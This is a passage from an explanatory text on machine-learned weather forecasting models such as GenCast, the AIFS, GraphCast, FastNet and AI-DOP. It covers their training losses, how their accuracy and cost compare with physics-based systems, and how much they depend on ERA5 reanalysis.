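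The network learns to remove noise that developers add to real ERA5 examples, and its training still uses a squared error. When the candidate is pure noise, the best guess is still 20 in both towns. But suppose after a few refinements the candidate happens to have slightly more wind in the first town. A gust is now more likely there than in the second town, so the next refinement strengthens it. By the end, the forecast has a gust of about 40 in one town and calm air in the other.

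GenCast has an encoder, processor and decoder similar to GraphCast's, and its processor is a transformer. It trains only on single steps. A 15-day forecast consists of 30 steps and takes about eight minutes on one chip. The members of an ensemble can run in parallel.

Price and colleagues compared forecasts of humidity around Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts contained about as much fine detail as ERA5, both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 GenCast forecasts was blurry, and so was GraphCast's single forecast, as one would expect if training a network on squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible futures.

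Averaging also makes forecast winds too weak. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average is no wind, even though the speed is 20 in both cases. GraphCast's wind speeds have a large bias toward weak winds, while GenCast's have very little.

### The AIFS and the ranked probability score

ECMWF's own learned system, the AIFS, also has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. ECMWF trained the first version on squared error, and its forecasts lost detail with lead time. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, present an ensemble version that trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead. For an ensemble of M forecasts x₁ … x_M and an outcome y, the score is

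CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

Lower is better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second gives credit for differences among the forecasts. With a single forecast the second term is zero, and the score is just the absolute error. For the first of the two towns, an ensemble of two could score as follows:

| Forecasts for the town | Score if the gust comes | Score if it stays calm | Average |
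|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 and 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ensemble that contains both real possibilities scores best, and the blurred one has lost its advantage.

The AIFS ensemble produces different forecasts by drawing new random numbers for each member at every six-hour step and using them to adjust the calculations in the processor. Training determines how these numbers affect the forecast. Training with larger ensembles would take more computation, so the higher-resolution version trained with only two members, and Lang and colleagues had to correct the score for such a small ensemble. The usual correction replaces M² with M(M − 1), where M is the number of members. But with two members, if one forecast is exactly right, the other has no effect on the score. If the gust of 40 comes, forecasts of 40 and 400 get a perfect 0. The AIFS therefore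 trains on a mixture of 95% corrected score and 5% original.

The score also evaluates each variable at each place separately. If a storm will bring a gust to exactly one of two towns, a two-member ensemble with gusts in both towns in one member and in neither in the other scores just as well as an ensemble whose members each put a single gust in a different town. Lang and colleagues nevertheless found realistic detail and no visible blurring in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Multi-step training may help, because an impossible state is a bad starting point for the next step.

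The AIFS ensemble also smooths the old state to a grid of about 300 kilometres before adding the predicted change, so the network has to generate the fine detail afresh at each step. Without this smoothing, a model that predicts changes has to cancel a storm exactly in its old position when it moves the storm to a new one, and small mistakes leave traces that later steps build on.

The network has 229 million parameters. Training on ERA5 took about a week on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The last stage of training used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023, which are closer than ERA5 to the states the system starts from in daily use.

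### Sharp single forecasts and FastNet

Subich and colleagues wanted a sharp forecast without an ensemble, so they changed the squared error itself. They split each weather map into patterns of different sizes. For one size, let a be the strength of the forecast pattern divided by the real strength. The squared error formula above, with a in place of σ, can then take this form:

(a − 1)² + 2a(1 − ρ)

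The first part penalises a pattern of the wrong strength, and the second penalises a pattern in the wrong place. Weakening the pattern reduces the second part, which is why blurring pays off. The new loss closes that escape by replacing a in the second part with a² or 1, whichever is larger:

(a − 1)² + 2·max(a², 1)·(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, the blurred forecast (a = 0.6) now has a loss of 0.96, and the one with realistic strength (a = 1) has a loss of 0.8. Briefly retraining GraphCast with this loss improved its effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres.

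The Met Office, Britain's weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute adopted the same idea for FastNet, a model similar to GraphCast but with a coarser grid of about 100 kilometres. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *FastNet* together with two other changes to the loss. The modified loss kept much more small-scale detail and raised the ordinary error by only a few percent. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian (2022), it restored much of the storm's structure, and at longer lead times its peak winds were closer to ERA5. With either loss, the model still made the pressure at the storm's centre too high, probably because of the coarse grid.

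The second change penalises errors in how quickly values vary from place to place. Without it, wind fields calculated from FastNet's forecasts of Storm Ciarán (2023) contained a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh and appears in neither the atmosphere nor the training data. The extra penalty removed the pattern but, used alone, raised the ordinary error and put the storm too far west at long lead times. The third change scores wind speed separately from direction and gives speed more weight. This made the forecast winds less weak on average, but the strongest were still too weak.

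Combining all three changes kept most of the benefits, and the ordinary error stayed very close to the original model's. Dunstan and colleagues call the work a proof of principle because they had not searched for the best settings. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, published in July 2026, reports that FastNet's accuracy is close to that of the Met Office's physics-based global model, but FastNet is not yet operational.

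The new training incorporates physical principles, as the Met Office also says, but only in a limited sense. The loss rewards forecasts with the right amount of detail at each scale, but it doesn't require them to conserve mass or energy. The training also hasn't given FastNet any more readable parts. And a single sharp forecast still has to put the gust in one of the two towns, without indicating that the other was just as likely.

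### How much human knowledge remains

None of these networks contains the equations of the atmosphere, unlike hybrids such as NeuralGCM. Training found whatever they know about storms, which makes them look like a straightforward example of Sutton's bitter lesson. But their designers did contribute some knowledge:

- The mesh in GraphCast and the position terms in Pangu-Weather reflect the shape of the Earth.
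- The variables are mostly ones that meteorologists already used to describe the atmosphere, such as wind, temperature and humidity.
- Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere comes from a calculation, so GraphCast doesn't have to learn the seasons from scratch.
- The loss weights reflect judgements about which errors matter, and FastNet's extra terms reflect what forecasters know about realistic weather.

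Most of this gives the network information about where things are and what to aim for, but the network still has to learn how weather develops. That kind of help is consistent with Sutton's essay, since the vision networks he praises still have some assumptions about images built in. Dunstan and colleagues point out that very different architectures produce competitive forecasts, and conclude that the training data, the choice of loss and efficient computation matter at least as much as the architecture. Pangu-Weather is further evidence for this, because its training was unfinished and more computing would have improved it without any new meteorology.

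Bi and colleagues credit their three-dimensional design with a significant gain in accuracy. But they could not test all their design choices separately, so it is hard to say how much each piece of built-in knowledge contributed. Judged on architecture alone, the learned weather models are a fairly good example of the bitter lesson. They are a less pure example when the training data are included, because ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model.

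## How learned and physics-based forecasts compare on accuracy and cost

As recently as 2020, learned forecasts were far behind. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*, set up a common test for them: train on ERA5 up to 2016, then forecast the weather of 2017 and 2018 three and five days ahead, on a coarse grid of 32 by 64 points. The main score was the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a forecast of the 500-hectopascal height is 30 metres too high in one place and 40 metres too low in another, its RMSE is √((30² + 40²)/2), or about 35 metres. Converted to metres, the errors for that height were:

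| Forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average for that week of the year | 83 | 83 |
| Linear regression | 71 | 80 |
| Neural network | 64 | 77 |
| IFS on a 310-kilometre grid | 50 | 76 |
| Operational IFS | 16 | 34 |

At five days, the network was only slightly better than a forecast that ignores the present weather and gives the historical average for that week of the year. A version that stepped forward six hours at a time, as GraphCast does, had a five-day error of 159 metres, nearly twice the error of the historical average. Rasp and colleagues had kept the network simple on purpose, as a starting point for others. Nvidia's FourCastNet later reduced the five-day error to about 49 metres, still much larger than the IFS's error.

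### Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the choice of truth

*Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, outperformed the physics-based IFS on every variable tested, up to seven days ahead. The article quotes a survey in which researchers judged that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before learned models could beat physics-based ones. In tests on 2018 data, Pangu-Weather's errors were typically about 10% lower than those of the IFS. Its five-day error, for example, was 30 metres, against 34 for the IFS. Its forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts with 10 to 15 hours less lead time. Physics-based forecasts had been gaining about a day of lead time per decade, so this advantage equals roughly four to six years of progress.

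The comparison favoured Pangu-Weather, however. Researchers usually score forecasts against an analysis, and Bi and colleagues scored both systems against ERA5. Pangu-Weather starts from ERA5 and learned to reproduce it, but the IFS starts from ECMWF's operational analysis. If ERA5 puts Hamburg at 11.0 °C and the operational analysis puts it at 11.6 °C, the IFS starts with an error of 0.6 °C. ERA5's states for midnight and noon also draw on observations made up to nine hours later, which a working forecaster would not yet have.

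Bi and colleagues compared forecasts of 88 named tropical cyclones from 2018. Pangu-Weather's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 196 kilometres, against 272 for HRES. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat unfair" because only Pangu-Weather started from reanalysis.

*GraphCast* removes the advantage that Pangu-Weather had in its comparison with HRES. It scores GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, so both systems begin with an error of zero. It also starts GraphCast only at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5, like HRES, uses observations from up to three hours later. The test covered 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times in 2018, or 1,380 targets in all. The paper reports a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of them, and an error 7–14% lower for the 500-hectopascal height. For cyclones in 2018–2021, GraphCast predicted tracks significantly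 better than HRES did from 18 hours to almost five days ahead.

GraphCast's share of significant wins depends on which targets are counted. When the developers left out the highest level, at 50 hectopascals, the share rose from 89.9% to 96.9%, and without the two highest levels it was 99.7%. A different list of targets could have lowered it. Many targets are also near-duplicates, since a model that predicts the wind well at one height will usually predict it well at the next. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the wins.

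Other papers have adopted the rule of scoring each system against its own analysis, including *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which also converts all forecasts to a grid of 1.5°, or about 170 kilometres at the equator. The common grid makes models comparable, but the scores then reflect little of the extra detail in a physics-based model that calculates the weather every 9 kilometres.

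### Ensembles

Beating HRES was easier than beating the ECMWF ensemble, because HRES is a single forecast and squared error favors blurry single forecasts. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with the ensemble over 2019, using 50 forecasts from each system. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which favors ensembles that cover the real possibilities. Its largest gains were often in the first three to five days, when it scored 10–30% better on variables such as surface temperature.

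An ensemble made by starting GraphCast from 50 slightly different states beat the ECMWF ensemble on only 27% of the targets. Its forecasts were too similar to one another, so it consistently underestimated the uncertainty. A network that produces very accurate single forecasts can still give a poor idea of what else might happen.

Price and colleagues used a simple model of costs and losses to measure how much probability forecasts are worth to someone who has to act on them. If a city can prepare for a heatwave at a cost of 1, and would lose 20 if one arrived while it was unprepared, it should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The value of a forecast is the saving it makes possible, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing how common heatwaves are and 1 is perfect foresight. GenCast's value was 1.9 times that of the ECMWF ensemble for forecasts, made one day ahead,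 of a temperature that a place reaches about once in seven years.

The physics-based ECMWF ensemble had an advantage in the comparison because it started from up to two hours' more observations. But the scoring may have favoured GenCast in the first day or so, because treating a single analysis as exactly right rewards ensembles that are too narrow. The ECMWF ensemble also ran on a 0.2° grid in 2019, which ECMWF refined to 0.1° in 2023, so GenCast's result left open whether a learned ensemble could beat the finer version.

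### The systems now in daily use

The results for Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast are no longer current, because weather services have built their own learned systems. ECMWF ran several outside models as experiments, including GraphCast and FourCastNet, until May 2026, when it upgraded its own system, the AIFS, to version 2.

The AIFS went into daily operation in 2025, as a single forecast in February and as an ensemble in July. ECMWF (2025) announced that the single forecast outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including cyclone tracks. That figure is only the best case, so the ensemble evaluation in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) is more informative. It compares the AIFS ensemble, on a 30-kilometre grid, with the physics-based ensemble on its new 9-kilometre grid over a full year from March 2024. The AIFS ensemble was better for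 most of the upper atmosphere, by up to 25%, so the finer grid had not restored the physics-based system's lead. The AIFS ensemble's temperature forecasts were worse at 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up. ECMWF develops both systems, so its comparison is more credible than a company's test of its own product against someone else's.

Lang and Magnusson also list the faults of the AIFS ensemble. It produced traces of rain in deserts and blocky clouds, and its temperatures sometimes became unrealistically low in high places and around the Red Sea after day seven. Its forecasts also differed from one another more than their errors justified, probably because ECMWF gave it the same starting perturbations as the physics-based ensemble, which needs larger perturbations because its errors are larger.

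Version 2 extended the AIFS to ocean waves and snow cover. ECMWF reports that the single forecast substantially outperformed the newest version of the IFS on waves several days ahead, and that its snow cover was closer to observations. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version has more levels in the stratosphere, near where the first version was weak.

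The American weather agency, NOAA, put its own learned models into service on 17 December 2025. The AIGFS produces a single forecast and the AIGEFS an ensemble of 31 forecasts. Their physics-based counterparts are the Global Forecast System (GFS) and its ensemble, the GEFS. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the AIGFS as a GFS emulator that NOAA made by retraining an early research model from Google DeepMind.

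There is less published evidence for NOAA's models than for the AIFS. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) mentions a significant reduction in cyclone track errors at longer lead times. NOAA's launch material contains two claims about the ensemble that are hard to reconcile. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes the ensemble's skill as "comparable" to the GEFS's, while insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) cites early results in which it extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. If the second claim holds up, the gain equals most of a decade of progress at the old rate.

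### Scores against measurements

Scoring each system against its own analysis avoids penalising any system for its starting conditions, but an analysis can be wrong. ERA5's strongest gust in Storm Egon was almost 8 metres per second too weak, so a learned model that matched ERA5 exactly would get a perfect score despite making the same error. Physics-based models also benefit, because an analysis relies on the model's own short forecast wherever observations are scarce.

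ECMWF ran into this problem when it compared version 2 of its single AIFS forecast with version 1.1. In ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, version 2 appears worse at forecasting temperature near the ground when each version starts from and is scored against the IFS analysis of its own generation. Version 2 looks better when both start from and are scored against the newer analysis. The second test isn't neutral either, because only version 2 had trained on data from the new IFS.

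Measurements from weather balloons and ground stations avoid this problem, and Lang and Magnusson used them alongside the analyses. The AIFS ensemble could look worse than the physics-based one in the first days when compared with IFS analyses, but not when compared with measurements. This suggests that the IFS had benefited from its resemblance to its own analysis. At the stations, the AIFS ensemble predicted temperature better than the physics-based one at all lead times and rain better during the first half of the 15-day forecast, but it predicted wind speed at 10 metres above the ground less well.

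Checking forecasts against station measurements also introduces a bias. A thermometer in a valley measures the air there, while a model with a 30-kilometre grid predicts something closer to an average over the valley and the hills around it. The AIFS has the coarser grid, so station measurements probably make it look slightly worse than it is at predicting general weather. The lower score is still a fair measure of how well it predicts local conditions, which matter to someone living in the valley.

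### Local weather and rain

The early headline scores for learned weather models did not cover rain. Bi and colleagues left it out altogether, and GraphCast's and GenCast's developers excluded it from their main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data. Later evaluations include rain. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports much better rain forecasts after the developers built physical limits into the network's outputs.

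The most detailed recent test comes from NOAA and its partners. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (Smith, Pope and colleagues, 2026) presents Nested-EAGLE, a learned model with a 6-kilometre grid over the mainland United States and a coarser one elsewhere. The paper compares it with the GFS and with NOAA's regional physics-based model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which has a 3-kilometre grid and forecasts at most two days ahead. The test covered February 2024 to January 2025 and scored the forecasts against measurements from stations, balloons and aircraft.

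Near the ground in the United States, Nested-EAGLE had lower errors than both. It forecast temperature and wind more than four days ahead about as well as the GFS did one day ahead. But the GFS is a weak baseline here. Even at the start of a forecast, before either model has predicted anything, the HRRR's temperature error near the ground is 48% smaller than the GFS's. Nested-EAGLE trained on HRRR data and learned to reproduce their local detail.

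Nested-EAGLE's advantage shrank or vanished higher in the atmosphere. At about 1.5 kilometres, it led the GFS by roughly a day of lead time for the first day or two, but the two models did not differ significantly beyond four days. They were about equal throughout for the height of the 500-hectopascal level and the winds near 10 kilometres, so even a modern architecture doesn't guarantee that a learned model will beat a physics-based one. Smith and colleagues suspect that eight years of training data were too few, since models trained on 40 years of ERA5 do beat physics-based ones at these heights.

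For rain, they used the fractions skill score. In its usual form, it compares F, the share of a neighbourhood where the forecast rain exceeds some threshold, with O, the share where the observed rain does:

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

The sums run over many neighbourhoods, and a perfect score is 1. If a storm drops more than 10 millimetres of rain on a fifth of the area around Hamburg, a forecast that puts an equally large storm a few streets away has F = O = 0.2 and scores 1. A blurred forecast whose rain never exceeds 8 millimetres has F = 0 and scores 0, even if its rain is centred on the right place.

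By this measure, the HRRR gave the best rain forecasts at almost every threshold. Nested-EAGLE was slightly better only for very light rain, 1 or 2 millimetres in six hours. Smith and colleagues also compared where each model placed its own heaviest rain, whatever the amount, and Nested-EAGLE did best beyond six hours. It placed storms roughly correctly but made them too weak, because its developers had trained it on squared error. Smith and colleagues note a similar pattern in hurricane forecasts, where learned models tend to predict the track well and the intensity poorly.

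Training on probabilities reduces the blurring, but learned models can still underestimate heavy rain. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson found that both ECMWF ensembles warned early of a possible extreme event but underestimated the rain, the AIFS by more. They think its coarser grid is one likely cause. Two weeks later, during a French heatwave, the AIFS came closer to the measured temperatures, while the physics-based ensemble was too cool.

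Step 2 of the argument from weather, that learned models overtook the explicit one, is therefore well supported for large-scale weather up to about two weeks ahead, and for temperature near the ground. Physics-based models still have an advantage for heavy rain and some local winds.

### What a forecast costs

Learned models need much less computing to run than physics-based ones, and this is the least disputed part of the comparison. According to NOAA figures reported by TechSpot, the AIGFS takes about 40 minutes to forecast 16 days ahead and uses 0.3% of the computing resources that the GFS needs, while its ensemble version uses 9% of what the GEFS needs. In 2020, a ten-day IFS forecast occupied 11,664 processor cores for about an hour. The AIFS ensemble needs one graphics processor and less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. ECMWF says it uses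 about a thousandth as much energy as the physics-based system.

Part of that saving comes from the coarser grid. The IFS would need about (31/9)³ ≈ 41 times less arithmetic on a 31-kilometre grid than on a 9-kilometre one, because it would have fewer columns of air and fewer time steps. On equal grids, the factor of 1,000 might shrink to about 25. But a physics-based forecast on the coarser grid would also be less accurate. The AIFS beats the 9-kilometre version on most scores, so the factor of 1,000 is the relevant one for a user who cares about those scores.

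Forecasts that take less compute also make larger ensembles possible. An event with a 1% probability appears in an average of 0.5 forecasts out of 50, so an ensemble of that size often misses it. In an ensemble of 1,000, it would appear in about ten.

None of these figures includes training, as a NOAA official told TechSpot. The developers' own figures give an idea of its size:

| Model | Processors | Time | Processor-hours |
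|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (four networks) | 192 Nvidia V100 | about 16 days each | about 295,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 Google TPU v4 | about 4 weeks | about 21,500 |
| AIFS ensemble (ERA5 stage) | 128 Nvidia H100 | about 1 week | about 21,500 |
| Nested-EAGLE | 64 Nvidia A100 | about 45 hours | about 2,900 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the processors differ greatly in speed. It also leaves out the computing used for abandoned experiments and for producing ERA5.

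ECMWF's figures allow an estimate of how long the AIFS must run to save as much energy as its training used. If each of the 51 forecasts in an ensemble takes a minute, the ensemble takes 0.85 processor-hours, and the 21,500 processor-hours of training used as much energy as about 25,000 ensembles. A physics-based ensemble uses about 1,000 times as much energy as a learned one, so training used as much as 25 physics-based ensembles, or about a week of forecasting at four ensembles a day. If all 51 forecasts together take a minute, training used as much energy as nearly 1,300 physics-based ensembles, or about eleven months of forecasting. ECMWF replaced the first AIFS ensemble after ten months, so on this second assumption it saved roughly as much energy as its training used.

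### Why the centres keep their physics-based models

ECMWF and NOAA have not retired their physics-based models, and the Met Office's learned model is not yet operational. ECMWF upgraded the IFS and the AIFS on the same day in May 2026. It plans to release the next IFS version in the second quarter of 2027 and expects to introduce another after installing its next supercomputer (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA's GFS and HRRR were both still operational in August 2026 (Smith et al., 2026).

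When ECMWF launched the AIFS ensemble, it said that its physics-based ensemble "remains indispensable for high-resolution fields and coupled Earth-system processes", meaning the atmosphere's interactions with the ocean, ice and land. ECMWF (2025) also noted that the AIFS relies on physics-based data assimilation for its starting states. Florian Pappenberger, then its director of forecasts and services, called the two systems complementary and said that users decide which suits them best. In NOAA's early tests, an ensemble that combined the two kinds of forecast beat either kind alone, which gives NOAA another reason to keep both.

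A forecasting centre may keep its main system even when a learned model scores better. In October 2026, ECMWF (2026) introduced an experimental learned model for air pollution, dust and ozone. Over the summer of 2024, it had lower errors for airborne particles than the physics-based system on all five forecast days that both covered. Laurence Rouil, who directs the European air-quality service that uses these forecasts, still described the physics-based system as the benchmark for accuracy and reliability.

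## How much of the learned models' skill comes from physics-based systems

Weather services also keep their physics-based systems because the learned models depend on them. Nearly all the learned models that beat physics-based forecasts train on a reanalysis, usually ERA5, which ECMWF made with a version of the IFS. Each forecast also starts from an analysis that a physics-based system has just produced. A developer could remove one of these dependencies and keep the other.

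In daily operation, the AIFS starts each forecast from a state produced by ECMWF's data assimilation. If the assimilation broke down on Monday, the AIFS would have no current state from which to forecast Saturday's weather in Hamburg. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, call this a "hard dependency on 4D-Var". Training can also tie a model to one analysis system. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that fine-tuning ECMWF's model for forecasts several weeks ahead on the centre's operational analyses ties its skill to that source. To avoid this, the developers trained a second version on ERA5 alone.

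How much the training data contribute is harder to measure. NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center built the agency's learned models, and its deputy director, Daryl Kleist, attributed "much of the gain in skill" to training on analysis data (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*). Those data came mainly from the older physics-based systems.

Kleist's remark is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but other evidence fits it. Boucher and colleagues list nine models built on ERA5, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the AIFS, and note that all have about the same skill despite their different architectures. *AIFS* (2024) found a much smaller difference between the AIFS and GraphCast than between the AIFS and the IFS. Both findings support Dunstan and colleagues' view that training data matter at least as much as architecture. Neither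 shows how much of the data's value comes from physics, because ERA5 combines a physics-based model with real observations.

### What physics adds to ERA5

Wind shows how the physics in the IFS fills gaps in the observations. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the pressure force on large-scale moving air almost balances the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. The west wind u therefore follows from the slope of a pressure surface:

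u ≈ −(g/f) · ∂h/∂y

Here h is the height of the surface, y is the distance north, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.000117 per second at Hamburg's latitude. If the 500-hectopascal surface is 200 metres lower 1,000 kilometres to the north, the wind is 9.81 × 200 / (1,000,000 × 0.000117), or about 17 metres per second. The IFS contains the equations behind this balance, so a temperature or pressure reading can correct the wind in ERA5 even where nobody measured it.

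NOAA's Twentieth Century Reanalysis is an extreme case because it assimilates only surface air pressure. Sea temperatures and sea ice are prescribed, and the model reconstructs the atmosphere above. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) repeated the reconstruction with a hybrid of physics and machine learning. The hybrid's errors relative to ERA5 were about 55% smaller. Both reconstructions used the same pressure readings, so the improvement came from the forecast model and the assimilation method.

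*Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations* (Dravilas, Stoicescu and colleagues, 2026) measured what reanalysis adds to satellite images. The researchers trained a network to find weather fronts, the boundaries between air masses, over the North Atlantic and Europe. One version used only infrared images, and the other also used 28 fields from the ERA5 reanalysis. They scored each version by dividing the number of correct detections by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms, with a tolerance of 150 kilometres. Adding ERA5 raised the score from 0.402 to 0.575. Different weather services agree with one another only about as well as the satellite version scored. But the researchers could recover only 23% of the variation in winds near the ground from that version's internal representation, compared with 88% for temperature. Removing wind or moisture from the ERA5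 fields hurt detection most.

*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) found a similar effect in short forecasts of satellite cloud images, which improved at every lead time when the network also received ERA5 fields. Neither experiment isolates the contribution of the physics, because ERA5 also draws on measurements from balloons, aircraft and ships. The satellite-only networks lacked these measurements, which account for some of the gain.

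The model can also fill gaps in the observations incorrectly. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) points out that a model's systematic errors pass into a reanalysis wherever observations constrain the reanalysis only weakly. Regional studies have found persistent errors in ERA5's rainfall and near-surface wind.

### How a copy can beat the original

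GraphCast's training archive contains about 13 trillion numbers, all produced by an assimilation system built around the IFS, and training compresses them into 36.7 million weights. One could therefore argue that a learned weather model is partly a compressed copy of the physics-based one. On this view, the record of learned models in weather forecasting mainly shows that a copy can run much faster than the original.

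The learned models must do more than copy the IFS, because they forecast better than it does. *AIFS* also reports better scores than the IFS against weather balloons and ground stations, so the advantage doesn't come only from resembling the analyses that forecasts are usually scored against.

This is because the networks learn from states that observations have already corrected. Suppose the IFS makes the air over Hamburg 0.1 °C too warm in every six-hour step. Nothing corrects this during a five-day forecast, so the error grows to 2 °C after 20 steps. In the reanalysis, suppose a thermometer reading removes four-fifths of the error at every step, as in the earlier example. The analysis then settles at 0.025 °C too warm, because each short forecast raises the error to 0.125 °C and the next reading brings it back down.

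A network trained on these analyses learns the change from one to the next. Both analyses are too warm by the same 0.025 °C, so the change between them is correct. If the network has learned that change well, its five-day forecast is still only 0.025 °C too warm, while the IFS forecast is off by 2 °C.

If no thermometer or other observation affected the estimate for Hamburg, the IFS's drift would go uncorrected and the network would learn it. The compressed-copy argument is therefore strongest where instruments observe the atmosphere poorly. Where observations are plentiful, the training data contain information that the IFS's own forecasts lack.

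This kind of training can reduce errors in the forecast model but not in the starting state. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better forecast model could add one or two days of lead time, while better starting states could add four or five. They also report that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. Developers who want to replace the physics-based analysis therefore aim to make forecasts more accurate, as well as independent of physics-based systems.

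### Replacing the analysis

FuXi Weather, a Chinese system, makes its own starting states on a 0.25° grid. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *FuXi Weather*, gave it microwave readings from three satellites and measurements of how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals, but no readings from ground stations. Every six hours, one network combines the new data with the system's previous forecast, and other networks then forecast ten days ahead. The researchers started the test with a state of all zeros, so the system had to build up its estimate of the atmosphere from the observations.

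Over the year to June 2024, HRES was more accurate than FuXi Weather at short lead times, partly because the researchers scored HRES against its own analysis. FuXi Weather became more accurate after 2 to 3.25 days for humidity, but only after 7.5 to 8 days for the height of pressure surfaces. Its forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height remained useful for 9.5 days, compared with 9.25 for HRES. Without the previous forecast as an input, they remained useful for only 8.25 days. Satellite readings evidently do not determine the state of the atmosphere by themselves, so even a system without physics needs a good first guess.

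Sun and colleagues emphasise central Africa, where FuXi Weather beat HRES at almost all lead times for surface temperature, surface pressure and low-level wind. However, they scored FuXi Weather against ERA5. Central Africa has few weather stations, so ERA5 depends more on the IFS there, and agreement with ERA5 is weaker evidence of accuracy than in Europe.

FuXi Weather no longer needs a physics-based analysis each day, but it still depends on the ERA5 reanalysis for training. Its forecasting networks learned from 37 years of ERA5 data. Its assimilation network trains on one year and needs retraining every month on the latest data, so the system relies on ECMWF to keep extending ERA5.

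Aardvark Weather replaces the whole sequence, from raw observations to local forecasts, with one learned system. It takes in data from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons, and produces global forecasts on a coarse 1.5° grid. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that these forecasts beat NOAA's physics-based GFS for several variables and lead times. Sun and colleagues judged an earlier version of Aardvark less accurate than ECMWF's HRES, which is harder to beat than GFS. Aardvark was trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, and *GraphDOP* (2024) classes it as a hybrid. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems that forecast directly from observations still use reanalysis in training.

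### Training on observations alone

ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) project uses only observations, without ERA5 or a physics-based analysis. Its network, GraphDOP, receives the observations from one 12-hour window and learns to predict those in the next, each at the place and time of the measurement. No training example contains a complete state of the atmosphere. To predict what a satellite will measure over the Atlantic tomorrow, the network has to learn from the observations how clouds, temperature and wind develop.

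*An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as the first skilful medium-range forecasts made from observations alone. *Learning from Nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that GraphDOP combines different types of observation into a single internal representation of the weather. GraphDOP can also predict the wind where no instrument measured it, which means it has learned some of the relationships that the IFS gets from equations.

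Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, compared its forecasts with those of the IFS at the same resolution, using measurements from June 2022 as the truth:

| Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Grid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, wind and pressure-surface height aloft | about 100 km | About equal for 24–36 hours, then the IFS is better |
| Temperature 2 metres above the ground | about 30 km | GraphDOP starts with an error of 1.8 °C against 2.4 °C, and the two are level by day 4 |
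| Wind 10 metres above the ground | about 30 km | GraphDOP is better for all ten days |

The test covered one summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. The results near the ground probably also overstate its skill, because GraphDOP trains on station readings and can learn local differences that the grid of the IFS averages out. Weather services can correct a physics-based forecast for these differences afterwards. The comparison higher up is a better measure of how well the network has learned the dynamics of the atmosphere, and there its errors grow faster than those of the IFS.

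By April 2026, ECMWF was running a first prototype daily in close to real time. In November, its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described a real-time version, based on the AIFS, that runs daily on grids of about 100 and 30 kilometres. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five steps, carrying its estimate of the weather from each step to the next. This estimate serves the same purpose as the short forecast in 4D-Var, but the network produces it. The inputs include satellite soundings and observations from ground stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. Forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to hourly updates.

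*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that a system that runs entirely on observations is more vulnerable to instrument failures and recalibration. The observations can also depend partly on physics-based modelling. For example, AI-DOP's inputs include winds that specialists derive by tracking clouds in satellite images, and the specialists commonly use temperatures from a physics-based forecast to estimate the clouds' height.

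### A reanalysis without a physics-based model

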